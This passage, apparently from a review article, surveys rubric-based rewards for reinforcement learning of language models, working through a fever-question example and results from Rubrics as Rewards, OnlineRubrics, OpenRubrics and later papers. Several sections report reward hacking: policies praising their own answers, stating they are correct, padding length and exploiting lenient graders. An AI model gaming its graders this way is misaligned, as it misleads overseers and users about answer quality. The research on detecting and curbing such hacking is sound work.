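The long answer technically meets the first criterion, but it gives the advice in the last paragraph, which a frightened parent may never reach. The grader made no mistake, because the rubric has no criterion for where the advice appears. An answer that met the other three criteria and never mentioned a doctor would score 0.58, the same as the short answer.

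A designer would have trouble finding such faults by training a policy on each candidate reward, as Eureka does. A single run trains a language model on thousands of prompts, each with its own rubric, so no score shows how any one rubric performed.

### Fixed rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write all the rubrics before training and kept them fixed. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. For each question, GPT-4o (for medicine) or o3-mini (for science) used the reference answer to write an average of 7.5 criteria. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the team converted these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

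The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average of the 16 rewards from each answer's reward and divides by their standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. Only differences among the 16 rewards matter, so if they are all the same, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

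The team tried both the weighted sum and an "implicit" version, in which the grader receives the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall. The table shows its results on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The team trained on about 3,500 of these conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
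|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10 by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Adding either a rubric or a reference answer to the plain mark improved results by about eight points, and adding both improved them by twelve. When the model had a reference answer to work from, it wrote rubrics about as useful as those written by humans.

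However, HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test in the team's main comparison. A policy that learned to exploit this grader would do well on both. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, is a more independent test. The best rubric method beat training on a plain score by a relative 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 31 per cent on HealthBench.

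Removing the pitfalls left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty anticipating the mistakes a policy will make. Confusion over whether meeting a pitfall should raise or lower the reward may also have contributed. According to the paper, pitfalls describe good behaviour, so meeting one adds to the reward. But the prompt required each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and one published example applies to answers that don't mention the risks of correcting a patient's acidity too fast. In the weighted sum, an answer could earn 0.9 for leaving out that warning.

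### New criteria during training

A rubric written in advance can't cover behaviour that appears only once training has begun. Earlier researchers had found policies that praised their own answers, for instance by announcing that the following advice was the most relevant, and graders often gave them credit for relevance. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore add criteria while the policy trains. Each step of their method, OnlineRubrics, works as follows:

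1. The current policy answers a prompt, and so does a control model, which is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step.
2. o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, one from each model. It looks for differences that the existing rubric misses and for signs of reward hacking, and turns them into new criteria with positive weights.
3. A language model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
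4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the policy's answers on the original and new criteria together.
5. GRPO updates the policy. In the published algorithm, the new criteria then lapse, and the next comparison starts again from the original rubric.

For the fever question, comparing the two answers might produce a new criterion, "tells the parent to see a doctor in the first two sentences", with a weight of 6. The short answer would then score 13/18, or 0.72, and the long one 12/18, or 0.67. A long answer that opened with the advice would score 1, and the policy could learn to write that instead.

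People wrote the original rubrics but made none of the comparisons. o3-mini determines which differences matter and how much weight each gets, so its preferences substitute for human preferences.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on two datasets. One had 1,500 everyday prompts with about 10 criteria each, and the other had 1,864 expert problems in science and mathematics with about 18 each. The table shows tests from both. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model judge compares the policy's answers with another model's. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

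| Training reward | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Mark from 1 to 10 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 34.5 |
| Model-written rubrics | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human-written, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
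| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the untrained model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

OnlineRubrics beat using only human-written rubrics on every measure here. Criteria drawn from pairs of answers also worked better than criteria drawn from single answers, which supports the idea that comparing answers makes it easier for a model to spot what matters.

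The gains look much smaller when the win rate is controlled for length. Human-written rubrics raised the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate from 30.0 to 46.4 but did not change the length-controlled rate, so the policy seems mostly to have learned to write longer answers. OnlineRubrics raised the length-controlled rate by only two or three points over the original model. On GPQA-Diamond, its best result beat human-written rubrics by fewer than four of the 198 questions.

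Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric contains only some of them, the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing ones. Adding missing criteria therefore lowers this limit. The argument assumes that the criteria belong to the true reward, that their weights are correct and that the grader makes no mistakes. Using o3-mini doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

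People can inspect the criteria because they are written in plain sentences. One new criterion for a chemistry question required the answer to stay in one language. This addresses a known way of confusing graders, though the prompt had told o3-mini to look out for it. Another set of criteria printed under the same question is about nerve cells. This may only be a mistake in the figure, but such a mismatch would be easy to miss among the criteria for thousands of prompts.

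### Criteria from recorded preferences

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) start from pairs of answers that already have a preference label. A language model receives the prompt, both answers and the label, and writes a rubric of criteria that explain the choice. The criteria include hard rules taken from the prompt, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and general principles, such as original wording. The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and the team keeps the rubric only if the verdict matches the label.

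This filter is weak when there is only one pair. A rubric that had no influence on the verdict would still pass half the time if the model guessed. A rubric that reflects causal confusion could also pass, such as one that rewards detail when people preferred the longer answer for its accuracy.

Some of the labels also come from models and programs rather than people. For the medical data and some of the science data, two reward models ranked answers written by other language models. For one set of instructions, programs checked whether each answer followed them.

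The team used the filtered rubrics to train one model that writes rubrics and another that judges pairs with them. With 8 billion parameters each, the two models averaged 70.1 per cent on tests of judging, compared with 57.7 per cent before this training and 61.7 per cent for the best rival of similar size. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on their preferences raised its HealthBench score from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.7 for the next best judge.

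Comparisons can also set the weights of existing criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) treats each comparison as a limit on the possible weights, and tests this method with up to eight comparisons from each of 80 human raters. Suppose a physician prefers the short fever answer to one that meets the other three criteria but never mentions a doctor. The weight for seeing a doctor must exceed the combined weight of warning signs and medicine, though the two are equal in the table above. But if the physician also prefers the short answer to the long one, no positive weights will fit, because the long answer meets every criterion that the short one does, and the rubric needs a new criterion.

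### Graders that give credit too easily

The reward can rise while the answers get worse, either because the grader gives credit that an answer hasn't earned or because the rubric omits something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two faults by checking the grader against a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which used the same rubrics.

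They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science with the weak grader, but stayed between 15 and 28 per cent with the strong one. Larger policies exploited the weak grader in much the same way.

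The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size:

- The criterion had several parts and the answer met only some, for example by giving a dose but not how often to take it.
- The answer never stated the required point, and the grader inferred it.
- The answer covered the general topic but not the specific claim.

Before training, the weak grader's agreement with human experts on answers from older GPT-4 models was only about four to six points lower than the strong grader's, on a scale of 0 to 100. This gap mattered in training because GRPO favours whichever answers the grader overrates.

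The panel is also an imperfect standard. Its members agreed with the experts about as well as the strong grader did, so some of the credit they rejected may have been deserved. HealthBench scores still support the overall result. With the weak grader, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while with the strong grader it reached about 0.32 and stayed there. Each setting had only one training run.

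Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect the problem without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities should converge as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak grader, they stopped converging at about the time the panel's score peaked. The training reward kept rising almost to the end, so keeping the checkpoint with the highest training reward, which helped in BIRD, would have selected one from after the panel's score peaked.

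### Faults that no criterion covers

A better grader doesn't solve the second problem. The panel compared the model before and after medical training with the strong grader. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

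About 90 per cent of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. After training, the model's answers were 2.8 times as long. The judging instructions may have exaggerated the decline because they required the panel to score long lists with several errors lower than shorter, accurate answers.

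*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline and traced much of it to the weighted sum. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured coverage (the usual HealthBench score) and appropriateness (which uses physicians' criteria kept out of training). Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

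In a weighted sum, points for easy criteria can make up for missing an important one. The researchers tested this before any training by editing answers to 300 medical questions. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, which is similar to the change of about 1 point from rephrasing an answer.

### Making criteria count together

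*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses the problem by sorting the criteria into two to five groups and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for instance, the answer delays urgent care.

For the fever question, the first group might contain the criteria for seeing a doctor and feeding, worth 7 points together, and the second might contain those for warning signs and medicine, worth 5. The short answer still scores 0.58. The answer that never mentions a doctor drops from 0.58 to 0.42 because it also loses the points for feeding. The long answer still scores 1, but a failure clause for burying urgent advice would reduce its score to 0.42.

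With this method, the model scored 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness. Both scores are better than with the weighted sum, but appropriateness is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. According to the paper, the untrained model gets this score by giving cautious answers that leave out most of what the rubrics require. But training the same model to imitate ready-made answers, with no reward, gave about the same coverage as the grouped rubrics and kept appropriateness above the untrained model's. Imitation requires good answers to copy, and it lowered the model's score on multiple-choice medical questions from 65.2 to 59.5. Even so, it is a simple alternative worth trying first.

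Other remedies change the grading or the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that answers could earn credit by stating that they were correct, and required the grader to quote the text that supports each criterion. This should help when an answer never states the required point, but not with the long fever answer, whose last paragraph contains text the grader can quote. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits randomly chosen criteria at each step so that the policy can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training.

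### Nothing like a lifted cube

The three main methods use human judgment at different points, but in each one a model grades the answers during training.

| Method | Who writes the criteria | Who judges answers in training | How the team tested the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics as Rewards | A model, from reference answers | GPT-4o-mini | Physicians' criteria applied by a model; multiple-choice questions |
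| OnlineRubrics | People, with additions from o3-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | People's criteria and comparisons, both judged by models; questions with known answers |
| OpenRubrics | A model, from labelled pairs | A trained 8-billion-parameter model | Mostly benchmarks scored by models or fixed rules |

A model that grades text receives the whole answer, while one that grades videos of a robot can miss part of the result because of the camera angle. But the text grader can't see what happens when somebody follows the advice. In robotics, a grader can be checked against measurements from a simulator, such as the height of a cube or the force on a patient's arm, whereas for most open-ended questions it can only be checked by another reader.

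Strong models that judge answers without a rubric can disagree completely. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such models compared answers from the untrained model and the one trained on weighted sums. On medical questions, both preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66 per cent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94 per cent. On writing tasks, both almost always preferred the trained model. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1 per cent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90 per cent. A team that used only one of these judges on the science questions would have reported either a great success or a serious failure, and scientists would have to read the answers to find out which was right.
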